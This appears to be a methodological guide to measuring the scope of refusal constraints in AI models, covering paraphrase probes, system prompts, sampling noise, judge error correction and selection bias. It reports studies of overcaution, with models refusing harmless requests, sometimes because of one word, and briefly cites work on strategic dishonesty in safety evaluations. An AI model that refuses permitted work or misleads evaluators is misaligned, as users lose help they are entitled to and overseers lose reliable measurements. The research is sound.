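A single synonym may have associations of its own, so a tester needs several independent paraphrases of each probe. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) sampled 2,000 harmless prompts from three over-refusal datasets and generated five variants of each by changing words, changing the formality, making key words milder or harsher, or rewriting the whole prompt. Automatic checks rejected variants that strayed too far from the original meaning or barely changed the text.

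The researchers then sent about 10,000 prompts to nine models. For each refused prompt r, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and scored each pair:

score(a, r) = 0.4 · drift + 0.1 · probability shift + 0.5 · perplexity contrast

Here, *a* is the answered prompt. Drift is the distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' word fragments. Probability shift is the difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those fragments, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how poorly it predicts each prompt as a whole. The average over the five pairs is the refused prompt's confusion index. The researchers call the confusion severe when the index is at least 0.75.

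| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refused prompts with severe confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, but their values in the last column differ by a factor of about 100. Much of that difference comes from the cut-off of 0.75, which is just above Mistral's average index of 0.737 and further above Qwen's average of 0.670. If the scores follow a normal curve with the published spread, about 83% of Mistral's scores and 19% of Qwen's would exceed a cut-off of 0.70.

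It is also doubtful that the index measures inconsistency. The score rises as the two prompts become less similar by the model's measure, but a refusal is most clearly inconsistent with an answer when the prompts are nearly identical. The five neighbours can come from anywhere in the dataset, so they need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. Comparing refusals with nearby answers is sound, but these figures are weak evidence about how often a paraphrase changes a model's decision.

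An outsider usually can't compute the index anyway, because it requires the model's embeddings and probabilities. A simpler measure needs only the replies. If a model refuses j of the n phrasings of one question, the share of pairs of phrasings that it treats differently is

2j(n − j) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose a tester asks each question in six phrasings. One assistant refuses one phrasing of every question, so its refusals depend on wording. Another refuses all six phrasings of one question in six and answers everything else, so its refusals depend on the subject. Both refuse 17% of prompts, but among pairs of phrasings of the same question, the first assistant treats 33% differently and the second treats none differently. The tester has to send each phrasing several times, since random variation between identical prompts can look like an effect of wording.

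### The task, and asking for permission

A model may refuse one task and accept another on the same topic. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for something usable such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan then had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered about 29 in all four attempts by chance. Jordan notes that the experiment lacks a control in which the wording changes and the task stays the same, so softer wording may explain part of the result.

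If a tester asks the library assistant for a letter attacking the author and a plain summary of a musician's lawsuit, any difference in refusals may come from the task rather than the author. The tester can control for this by using the same neutral task, such as "Explain" or "Summarise", for every subject and testing other tasks separately.

The question "Are you allowed to discuss the lawsuit?" also changes the task, because it asks about the assistant's rules and the word "allowed" suggests that a restriction exists. The assistant might reply that it is not allowed, and then answer "What is the lawsuit about?" No published experiment seems to have measured how often this happens. The nearest evidence is a classification test by Liu and colleagues, in which three Chinese models sorted political requests that they often refused to carry out. Asking about a request is therefore a poor substitute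 for making it. A tester using the "allowed" wording should also try it on a harmless subject, such as the library's opening hours, to see how often the wording alone leads the assistant to say no.

### Earlier messages in the conversation

Each time a model replies, it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier refusals. To measure the effect, Jordan used 60 questions that each asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution. Nine commercial models received each question in separate conversations, sometimes directly and sometimes after another exchange. The table gives the share of questions that four of them answered:

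| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless factual question on the topic | After a larger version of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The harmless question lowered the share of requests answered in all nine models, by about 18 percentage points overall. The models usually refused the larger request, but their responses to a smaller follow-up varied. Opus 5 and Gemini were about equally willing to answer when asked directly, but a tester who followed each refusal with a smaller request in the same conversation would have found Opus answering two thirds of the time and Gemini almost never. An earlier refusal on an unrelated topic made two Claude models answer more often and five of the nine models answer less often.

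Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their own previous reply. This could explain why refusals follow refusals, but not why a harmless question has a similar effect. The effects may differ in size for other questions, because Jordan selected these ones for having been refused by Opus 5 at least once. Partial answers and replies on which the two judges disagreed counted as not answered.

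To control for earlier context, the tester starts a new conversation for every probe and switches off any memory feature. Random order still helps, because the provider may update the model during the test. If the tester sends all the questions about the lawsuit first and all the control questions afterwards, a change caused by the update will look like an effect of the subject. Random order spreads that change over both groups.

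### The system prompt

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that the system prompt affects a model's readiness to refuse (c) more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′).

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family has three versions at each of three levels of clarity, which range from a vague statement of the priority to explicit conditions with a fallback for unclear cases. The researchers gave ten open-weight models the same 600 harmful and 250 safe requests under every prompt and with no system prompt. Because of the cost, they gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests.

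The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain:

| What varied | Effect on c | Effect on d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |

The average c fell from 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More refusals are expected when the prompt favours refusing. The result for clarity is more informative, because detailed instructions also made the models refuse more without measurably improving their discrimination.

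The labels are a weak point. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with only 68.6% of 105 final labels. Most disagreements involved replies that offered a safe alternative. The main pattern still held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

Such a shift makes scope harder to estimate because it doesn't affect all probes equally. On the same normal-curve model, it would raise a refusal rate of 50% to about 60%, but a rate of 5% only to about 8%. Subtracting the refusal rate on controls that the model rarely refuses would therefore remove only part of the effect. If the slope stayed the same, a rise from 50% to 60% at step 2 of the library's graded series would move the midpoint out to about step 2.3, even though the constraint hadn't changed.

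A tester should therefore use one system prompt for every probe and every model, and publish its text. In a consumer app the system prompt is usually hidden, so the tester can only report the app and the date. Wording can also lower the estimate. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral instructions can reduce refusal across model types and scales.

### The language of the prompt

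Refusal training may cover one language better than another, and a translated word may be more or less alarming than the original. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked several open-weight models about eight subjects that are politically sensitive in China. GLM-4, GLM-Z1 and Phi-4 refused none of the 32 English prompts but refused three of the 16 Chinese ones (18.8%).

The English set ranged from neutral to provocative wording, while the Chinese set contained only the two strongest levels, so comparing the overall refusal rates can mislead. Qwen3-8B refused 12.5% of the English prompts and 25% of the Chinese ones, four prompts in each case. If its four English refusals were all on strongly worded prompts, it refused equally strong prompts at the same rate in both languages. The difference in wording can't explain the result for GLM-4, GLM-Z1 and Phi-4, because they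 answered even the provocative English prompts. But a difference of three prompts in 16 could easily be chance in any one model.

The direction of the effect also varies. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that accept images as well as text. Several refused more often in English, and the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese. Yet all nine gave replies closer to the Chinese state's position when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points. A lower refusal rate in one language therefore doesn't mean the model answers more freely in it. A tester should send the same probes in each language, have native speakers check the translations, and report the results separately.

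### A minimal-pair set for the library

Suppose that the author is called Ann Marsh, and that Paul Dean, an equally well-known author, also faces a lawsuit. The tester starts with "Summarise the lawsuit against Ann Marsh." There are three things to vary: the name, the word "lawsuit" (replaced with "court case") and the task (replaced with a letter to a newspaper criticising the author over the case). Combining these changes in every way gives eight prompts. The table shows the four that ask for a summary, with invented refusal rates under four possible rules:

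| Prompt | Marsh's case is off limits | The word "lawsuit" triggers refusal | Name and word are both needed | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh, "lawsuit" | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Marsh, "court case" | 93% | 12% | 12% | 93% |
| Dean, "lawsuit" | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Dean, "court case" | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the case itself is off limits, changing the name removes most refusals and changing the word makes almost no difference. If the word is the trigger, the reverse happens. In the last column, changing only the name or only the word leaves the refusal rate at 90% or more. Someone who made one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered, so the tester needs to test all the combinations.

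A rule triggered by Marsh's name would produce the same figures as a rule about her case. Two more probes can distinguish them. One is a question about the plot of Marsh's first novel, and the other describes the case without naming her. The model should answer the first and refuse the second if the rule is about the case, and do the opposite if her name triggers the rule.

The four letter prompts show whether the task matters. If the assistant summarises Dean's case but won't write a letter criticising him, it is probably cautious about attacks on living people in general. Each of the eight prompts should have several paraphrases, because "court case" is not a perfect synonym and one odd phrasing can distort the results from a small set. Frank also compared 46 models on sensitive Chinese subjects and matching Western ones, starting with eight prompts of each kind. Kimi K2's refusal rate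 was initially 88 percentage points higher on the Chinese subjects, but the gap shrank to 9 points with 32 prompts of each kind.

Frank reports that Chinese models refuse even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, which suggests a rule about the topic. He says Microsoft's Phi-4 refuses only provocative prompts, such as one that calls Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, which suggests a reaction to wording. The evidence for Phi-4 is weaker than it sounds, because in the published comparison the model refused no English prompts, even provocative ones, and the Chinese set contained no neutral questions.

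### Whether a word-triggered refusal counts

A constraint's behavioural scope includes every prompt on which it adds enough refusals, whatever triggers them, so separating these patterns may seem pointless. For example, if the library's constraint makes the assistant refuse prompts that contain "lawsuit", those prompts are within its scope.

The tester sees replies to only a few dozen prompts and has to predict the rest. The first refusal could mean that the assistant avoids Marsh's case or that it avoids the word "lawsuit". These explanations lead to opposite predictions for both "Can you recommend a thriller about a lawsuit?" and "Why is Ann Marsh in court?"

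The two descriptions also imply different extents. A rule about the case had an extent of 0.09% in the library's ordinary traffic, where one question in a thousand concerns it. If five questions in a thousand contain the word "lawsuit", and d is 0.8 on those and 0 elsewhere, the extent is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4%, more than four times as large. A rule triggered by the word would affect more readers, but anyone who wrote "court case" could still get a full account of what Marsh is accused of.

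## Repeated sampling and errors in labelling refusals

A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, even when the wording, context and system prompt stay the same. A program usually labels each reply as a refusal or not, and some of the labels will be wrong. Both problems matter most for prompts that the model seldom refuses, where a few chance or mislabelled refusals can make a constraint look wider than it is.

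### Temperature and seed

A language model writes its reply one word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible fragment, and the software picks one at random. The temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and at temperature 0 the software takes the most likely fragment. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should reproduce the same picks.

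Suppose the library assistant's reply to some question opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.3 and with "The" with probability 0.7, and it refuses only when it opens with "Sorry". The assistant then refuses 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% at temperature 0.5 and never at temperature 0. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to get consistent results may therefore measure a different refusal rate from the one users see.

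Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful prompts with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies in total. Another language model, the judge, labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. On average, the five seeds produced more than one label for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

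At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to only 73.4% of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. A fixed seed or a low temperature is also a fragile remedy because it works only on exactly the same model, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

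For Llama, a single reply matched the most common label among all 20 replies to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared each reply only with the five at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too high because each reply is counted among those it is compared with. They are also averages that include many prompts the model plainly refuses. On 112 requests that seemed to concern copyrighted text, a single reply would match the most common label only 57% of the time on average. A tester looking for a boundary works mainly with prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and should expect reliability closer to 57% than to 92.5%.

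Repeating a prompt gives an estimate of how often the model refuses it. With n replies and a true refusal rate r, the standard error of the measured rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is 16 percentage points for ten replies at a true rate of 50%. Even zero refusals in ten replies is compatible with a true rate of 31% (the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval).

### When to list a prompt as refused

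Many tests reduce these rates to a list, on which a prompt or topic appears if it draws enough refusals. The meaning of "enough" can matter more than the model's behaviour. The table gives the chance that a prompt gets onto the list under three rules, if its replies are independent:

| True refusal rate | At least 1 refusal in 10 replies | At least 3 in 6 | At least 10 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
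| 15% | 80% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 66% | 59% |
| 80% | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |

Suppose the library assistant refuses each of 1,000 ordinary questions 5% of the time. A tester who lists every question with at least one refusal in ten replies would list about 400. A tester who requires at least three refusals in six replies would list about two.

Jordan took the 40 questions that Claude Opus 5 had suggested, asked each one four times, and counted it as refused if the model refused at least once. Nine questions were counted as refused. The expected count would also be about nine if the model refused each question on about 6% of attempts, so the count alone can't show whether nine of the questions are sensitive or all 40 are slightly sensitive.

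An at-least-once rule makes sense when missing a refusal is worse than wrongly flagging one. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used this rule to remove refusals from a collection of edited texts. It asked a judge about each reply twice and discarded the reply if either verdict was "yes". A false alarm there meant losing one text, but in an estimate of scope it means wrongly counting a prompt as covered by the constraint.

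The extent of a constraint is an average of refusal rates, so a tester who wants to measure it doesn't need a list of refused prompts. Counting the prompts on such a list would give a prompt refused 5% of the time the same weight as one refused 95% of the time.

### The same prompt, new prompts and later dates

Sending the same prompt again shows how often the model refuses that prompt. It says little about other prompts of the same kind. *Beyond the Singular* separates the two sources of error in a formula for the variance of an average over many prompts (2025). For n prompts with k replies each, it is

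variance = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

where μ is the average rate over all prompts of the kind and σ is the standard deviation of the rate from one prompt to another. More replies per prompt reduce the first term and leave the second unchanged.

Take the questions about the author's other affairs, which the library assistant refuses 30% of the time on average, and suppose that σ is 0.3 because it refuses some of them nearly always and others hardly ever. A tester who can afford 100 replies could spend them in several ways:

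| Prompts | Replies to each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 13.9 points |
| 25 | 4 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 points |

Even with unlimited replies to the same five prompts, the standard error would stay at 13.4 points. New prompts are therefore a better use of the budget when estimating the average rate across prompts. Testers still need repeats to find the rate on a particular prompt, such as one they want to list or one that may lie on a sharp boundary.

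Repeats can also help more when the tester compares two models on the same prompts, because some of the variation between prompts cancels. Wang found that random variation between answers usually contributes more error to such comparisons than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models problem by problem lowered the standard error of the difference from 6% to 4%, and averaging repeated answers as well lowered it to between 1% and 2%. But those models tended to do badly on the same questions. A constrained model and a comparison model may disagree completely on some prompts and not at all on others, in which case the choice of prompts remains the main source of error.

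Averaging does not remove the effect of a choice that the tester never varies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts temperature, model and scoring method among such choices and recommends reporting separately how much the result depends on them.

Repeating the test on a later date shows whether the result still holds for the model the provider now serves. Providers often offer version names that suggest an unchanging model, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they may alter the software, hardware or model behind such a name, and outsiders mostly don't check. The refusals in the compressed version of Perplexity's R1-1776 show that a technical change of this kind can affect a constraint.

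Testers can detect some changes by sending the same set of prompts at intervals. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, developed a strict version to catch resellers that advertise one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. They collect obscure questions with numerical answers and keep those to which the genuine model repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong. They then ask the genuine model again, count how often its answers differ from the stored ones, and calculate a 99% upper confidence bound on that rate. They ask the suspect service the same questions and test whether its rate of differing answers exceeds the bound.

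For example, if the genuine model departed from 8 of 100 stored answers, the bound would be about 17%, and the suspect service would fail the test with 24 or more departures. Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions of a model in the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model against itself.

A developer could change a model's refusals without affecting its memory for obscure facts, so a reference set for scope should also contain refusal probes. These should include prompts that the model almost always refuses, prompts that it almost always answers, and prompts near the boundary, where a small shift changes the refusal rate most. If the refusal rates on this set have changed between two dates, the tester should not pool the results, since each set of results may be correct for the model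 tested on that date.

### What counts as a refusal

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, set out to sort ChatGPT's replies into refusals and compliance but ended up with eight categories. Of the 1,706 replies in their final dataset, 346 rejected the request outright. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 contradicted an assumption in the prompt, 21 disavowed an answer and then gave it, and three urged the user to consider ethics or safety. They counted all five categories as refusals, for a refusal rate of 38%. Counting only outright rejections would give 20%.

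Later papers define refusal differently. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) rewrote a standard judge's instructions so that it no longer counted a reply as a refusal if the reply declined the request and then gave general information about the subject. The judge in *Refusal Steering* (2025) uses a much broader definition with twelve categories, because Chinese models often respond to political questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the official account, without any phrase like "I can't answer that".

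Some replies are neither refusals nor answers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels these "ambiguous", for example when a reply asks the user to supply a missing text. It includes ambiguous replies in the total when calculating the refusal rate, whereas *The Evaluation Game* excludes them. If a model refuses 30 times, answers 50 times and gives 20 ambiguous replies, its refusal rate is 30% by the first method and 37.5% by the second.

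The definition of refusal also affects how unstable a model seems. When Larsen pooled responses from all four temperatures, 24.9% of prompts received more than one of the three labels. Counting partial help as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%. More than half of the unstable prompts had therefore produced only refusals and partial help.

Suppose the library's assistant answers a question about the lawsuit with "I'd be happy to tell you about her novels." A tester who counts only outright refusals would miss this, although the constraint may work in just this way. But a broad definition would also count it as a refusal when the assistant points out a mistake in the question. The tester should settle the definition before seeing the results and apply it to both the tested model and the comparison model. Reporting the rates under both a strict and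 a lenient definition requires no extra queries. For models' predictions of their own refusals, the choice of definition changed the conclusion.

### Keywords, model judges and people

The cheapest labelling method is a keyword rule that flags replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model judge reads the whole reply, and people are the usual standard for checking both. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, compared a keyword rule and a judge fine-tuned to recognise refusals with human labels on 200 replies, of which 94 were refusals:

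| Method | Refusals caught, of 94 | Other replies wrongly flagged, of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 53 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 87 | 13 |

The judge was more accurate overall than the keyword rule, but it produced more than three times as many false positives. At these error rates, if a model truly refuses 2% of some group of prompts, the estimated refusal rate would be about 5% with the keyword rule and about 14% with the judge. The judge would therefore give the worse estimate far from the constraint's core, where refusals are rare.

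Error rates also differ between tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on replies to XSTest, a classifier called WildGuard agreed with the human consensus 96.3% of the time, while phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time. A keyword rule did far better in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), where the task was to recognise unanswerable questions and the keywords included "undefined" and "no solution". An audit found four false alarms in 4,500 replies, though another language model did much of the auditing.

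Human annotators also disagree about how to label replies. In the XSTest comparison, pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies, and WildGuard's apparent errors were on partially compliant replies, where the annotators were divided. It may mean little to call a judge's label an error when people disagree about the same reply.

Changing the judge can change the result by several percentage points. When Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 replies, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87% as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80%. Claude also gave mixed labels to identical replies, for nine of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B had given the same reply five times. This inconsistency accounts for at least nine of the 81 prompts on which Qwen had seemed unstable at temperature 0.

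### Correcting the observed rate

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of other replies that it labels as not refusals. If θ is the true refusal rate, the observed rate p consists of the refusals that the judge catches and the other replies that it wrongly flags:

p = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

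Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for evaluations judged by a language model.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.92, and labels 12% of 1,000 replies as refusals. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.92 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04/0.87, or 4.6%. Of the 120 flagged replies, about 44 are refusals and 76 are false alarms.

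The same judge does much less harm near the core:

| True refusal rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged replies that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.3% | 1% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 43% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 89% |
| 0% | 8.0% | 100% |

False alarms can occur only when the model hasn't refused, and far from the core it almost never refuses. With this judge, the observed refusal rate never falls below 8%, however distant the prompts. A tester who fitted a curve to a graded series could mistake this for a background level of refusal in the model. Repeating the prompt doesn't necessarily help, because a judge that misreads a certain kind of polite caveat will misread it every time. Even if the errors were independent, a prompt that the model never refuses would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm in ten replies.

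The correction depends on accurate error rates. Lee and colleagues show that refusals may be more common in the hand-labelled sample than in the test, as long as the judge is equally reliable on each type of reply in both. Replies far from the core may not meet that condition. An answer to a prompt near the lawsuit may be full of legal caveats that look like refusals, while an answer about the plot of a novel has none. If the judge's specificity were 0.92 near the core and 0.98 far from it, an observed refusal rate of 12% on distant prompts would mean a true rate of 10.8%, and using the near-core specificity would wrongly reduce it to 4.6%. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors on replies from the region where the estimate will apply. A corrected rate below zero suggests that the error rates were measured on unrepresentative replies, although chance can also produce one.

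Published refusal rates often do not account for this source of error. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used a pattern detector that reads the first 400 characters of each reply, and found that their trained models refused 40.8% of OR-Bench-Hard's safe prompts. The five training runs differed by less than one percentage point. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that their confidence interval does not cover errors by the detector. If the detector had the same error rates as the keyword rule that Quan and colleagues tested, the true rate would be about 70%. Nobody has shown that it does, but the narrow interval does not rule out an error that large.

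### Judge error in comparisons between models

Attributable refusal is a difference between two rates, and subtraction removes some of the judge's errors. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the false alarms cancel and

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · d

For the judge above, the observed difference is 87% of the true difference. So a judge with many false alarms inflates each model's measured refusal rate but slightly reduces the measured attributable refusal.

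The errors don't cancel if the judge's error rates differ between the two models, perhaps because one adds more caveats. Suppose neither model ever refuses, and the judge's specificity is 0.92 on the tested model and 0.97 on the comparison model. The tester would then measure 5 percentage points of attributable refusal when the true value is zero.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the correction divides by J, a low value magnifies every error in the inputs. In one case, applying a single set of error rates to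 both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler advises researchers to measure J separately for each model and report both values with confidence intervals.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the test replies and from the hand-labelled replies that supplied the error rates. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

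[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of test replies, m₀ the number of hand-labelled replies that are not refusals, and m₁ the number that are. In the example with an observed rate of 12%, suppose the tester has 1,000 test replies and 100 hand-labelled replies of each type. The standard error of the corrected 4.6% is then 3.2 percentage points. A simple 95% interval runs from 0% to about 11%, so the tester can't rule out that the model never refuses these prompts.

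About 86% of that variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. With 1,000 hand-labelled non-refusals, the interval would narrow to between 1.6% and 7.6%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of hand labels between refusals and non-refusals, which for this judge gives a ratio of about nine non-refusals to every refusal. A random sample of replies from far outside the core will contain mostly non-refusals anyway.

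In a test on human votes about which of two chatbots had given the better reply, the correction brought the estimates closer to the human result for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained that result 95% to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges assessed on that task was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone.

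In the library example too, if the tester hand-labelled a random sample of 200 distant replies, the standard error at a true refusal rate of 4.6% would be 1.5 points, less than half that of the judge corrected with 200 hand labels. Where refusals are rare, a tester with a few hours to spare may do better to label replies by hand than to correct a judge.

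## From refused probes to an estimate of extent

Even if every label is correct, a list of 40 prompts that the library assistant refused isn't an estimate of the constraint's scope or extent. It doesn't show whether the tester tried 50 prompts or 5,000, how the tester chose them, or how many a model without the constraint would have refused. Any refusal rates given for the listed prompts are also probably too high, because the tester listed only prompts that had been refused.

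### Selection error

The crawler that Rager and colleagues built lists a topic if the model refuses at least three of six requests about it. Imagine applying this rule to 1,000 topics outside the constraint, each of which the model refuses 10% of the time out of general caution. The chance that a given topic gets onto the list is

P(at least 3 of 6) = Σ C(6, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(6−k) for k = 3 to 6, or about 0.016

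where C(6, k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of six. About 16 topics therefore get onto the list. On the six requests that put them there, the model refused these topics 51% of the time on average. On new requests the rate would fall back to about 10%, because only luck distinguished these 16 topics from the other 984. This is selection error, also known as the winner's curse.

The error is worst for topics that barely qualify. If the constraint covers 20 of the 1,000 topics and the model refuses those 20 topics 80% of the time, the rule lists nearly all of them, and their measured refusal rate is about 81%, close to the true rate. But the rule also lists about 16 of the 980 unaffected topics, so roughly 44% of the list consists of topics the constraint doesn't cover.

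Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the same error on public leaderboards of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. They ranked the models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits for each of 14 benchmarks. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. Among models of equal ability, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a score based on hundreds of tasks can be off by only a little. A topic's score in the crawler is based on six requests, so it can be off by 40 points.

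Xu and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no new tasks. It repeatedly draws a smaller sample of the existing tasks, ranks the models on that sample, and measures how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. After rescaling, this estimates the winner's excess. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average error to 0.73 points. But the theory behind the correction assumes many tasks, and six requests are far too few. Testers of refusals can usually write new requests with little effort, which is a simpler remedy.

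### Held-out confirmation

Held-out confirmation means retesting each topic the model is suspected of refusing, using prompts that were not used to find it. The tester stops searching and freezes the list of topics. Before sending any new prompts, the tester writes down how many each topic will get, how to label the replies, and how many refusals confirm a topic. The tester then sends the prompts and reports the results for every topic on the list, including those that were not confirmed.

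In the example with 20 affected topics, the search lists about 35 topics. If the tester sends six new requests on each and again requires three refusals, about 19 of the affected topics pass and usually none of the others do. This works only if the tester follows the rule as written. Giving each failed topic five more chances would raise an unaffected topic's chance of passing from 1.6% to at least 7.7%.

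The new prompts should also ask new questions, not paraphrase the prompt that first drew a refusal. A paraphrase may contain the same alarming word, and another refusal would then confirm an effect of wording that has little to do with the topic. Repeated refusals show only that the model refuses, so the tester should send the same new prompts to a comparison model to find out how much of the refusal is due to the constraint.

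The separation is necessary even though nobody trains the tested model on the probes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that when researchers try several instructions on the same labelled texts and keep the best, the bias comes from using the same data to choose and to evaluate, whether or not any training takes place.

A tester with few prompts can use them more efficiently by splitting them repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for comparing candidate instructions. The method freezes a shortlist after the search, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two. One part sets each candidate's weight and the other scores the weighted result. Averaging over many splits makes the result depend less on any one division. The statistical guarantees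 cover weights that change gradually, but would need extra conditions for a rule that simply picks the highest scorer. A strict cut-off such as three refusals in six is abrupt in the same way, so a tester who wants to keep one should use a single held-out set.

### Sampling from a stated population

A confirmed list shows that some refusals are real, but not how often users will encounter them. The extent E(D) is an average over a distribution of prompts D, so the tester needs to state which prompts D contains and then sample from them at random. "Questions that library users typed into the assistant in September" is a usable description, whereas "sensitive questions" is too vague because two testers could draw up completely different sets.

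Developers have the best access to such a population. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how to forecast a new model's behaviour from conversations with an older one. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. The forecast is the share of these replies that show some unwanted behaviour. After release, the developer measures the same rate in real conversations with the new model and compares it with the forecast. The forecast covers only one reply at a time, so it may miss changes in how users respond to the new model over a longer conversation.

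The library could estimate refusals in the same way from its own records. An outside tester has to use a public collection of user queries instead, or write questions to fit a description of the library's users. Either may differ from the real traffic, and the tester should say so.

When the constrained subject is rare, a simple random sample wastes most of its prompts. With one question in a thousand about the lawsuit, 400 random prompts have only a 33% chance of including any. The tester can instead divide the population into groups, sample each separately, and weight the results:

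E = Σ w(g) · d(g)

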